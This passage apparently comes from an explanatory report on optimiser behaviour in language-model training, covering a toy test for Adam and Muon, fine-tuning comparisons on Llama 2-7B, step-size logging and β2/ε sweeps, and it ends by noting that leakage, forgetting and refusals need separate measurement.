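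*Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (Qu, Huang and Horvath, 2026) gives a toy regression problem with exact answers: find weights W such that W·x = y, starting from zero and using shrinking steps. For x = (2, 1) and y = 3, sign descent ends at (1, 1) and Muon without momentum ends at (1.2, 0.6). Both solutions fit perfectly, so they have the same loss. Adam should end near (1, 1), and if it doesn't, the code may contain an error or ε may be too large. A script for this problem can also set one weight to zero halfway through, feed Adam zero gradients for it, and check whether it stays at zero. This check would have revealed Di Cecco's problem within seconds.

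Comparing Adam with a second optimiser is fair only if both get the same tuning effort, and even then the result can mislead when the team starts from an existing model. Qu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2-7B, which its developers had trained with Adam, on mathematics problems. Adam reached 61.7 per cent accuracy and Muon 57.4 per cent. In a smaller experiment, Adam did worse than Muon on a model they had first trained with Muon. A poor result from the second optimiser may therefore reflect a mismatch with the earlier training. The gap on the mathematics problems almost disappeared with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices.

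Running Adam in rotated coordinates shows whether it benefits from the network's own coordinates, but rotating all the weights of a large model together takes a lot of compute. Comparing twin models whose attention heads start with differently rotated weights takes less, since Singh's twins had already separated after one step. A control pair is needed to rule out rounding error as the cause of any separation.

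To log step sizes, the program only has to compute m̂/(√v̂ + ε) from the m and v that Adam already stores, and record the typical and largest absolute values in each layer. A value that stays well above 1 indicates overshoot. If v shrinks by almost exactly the factor β2 at every step, a spike may follow. The logging interval should depend on β2. Over 100 steps without new gradients, the effective step size grows by 5 per cent at β2 = 0.999 but 13-fold at β2 = 0.95, if ε is negligible.

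A sweep over four values of β2 and five of ε takes 8 runs if the team varies one setting at a time, or 20 for a full grid. The values of ε should be far apart, and the team must raise the learning rate when ε is large.

None of these checks directly measures data leakage, forgetting or refusals. A team that cares about one of these properties has to measure it while choosing the settings, as Kim and colleagues did with refusals. It should also test the model in the form people will use, since the forgotten text reappeared in Lang and colleagues' models only after compression.
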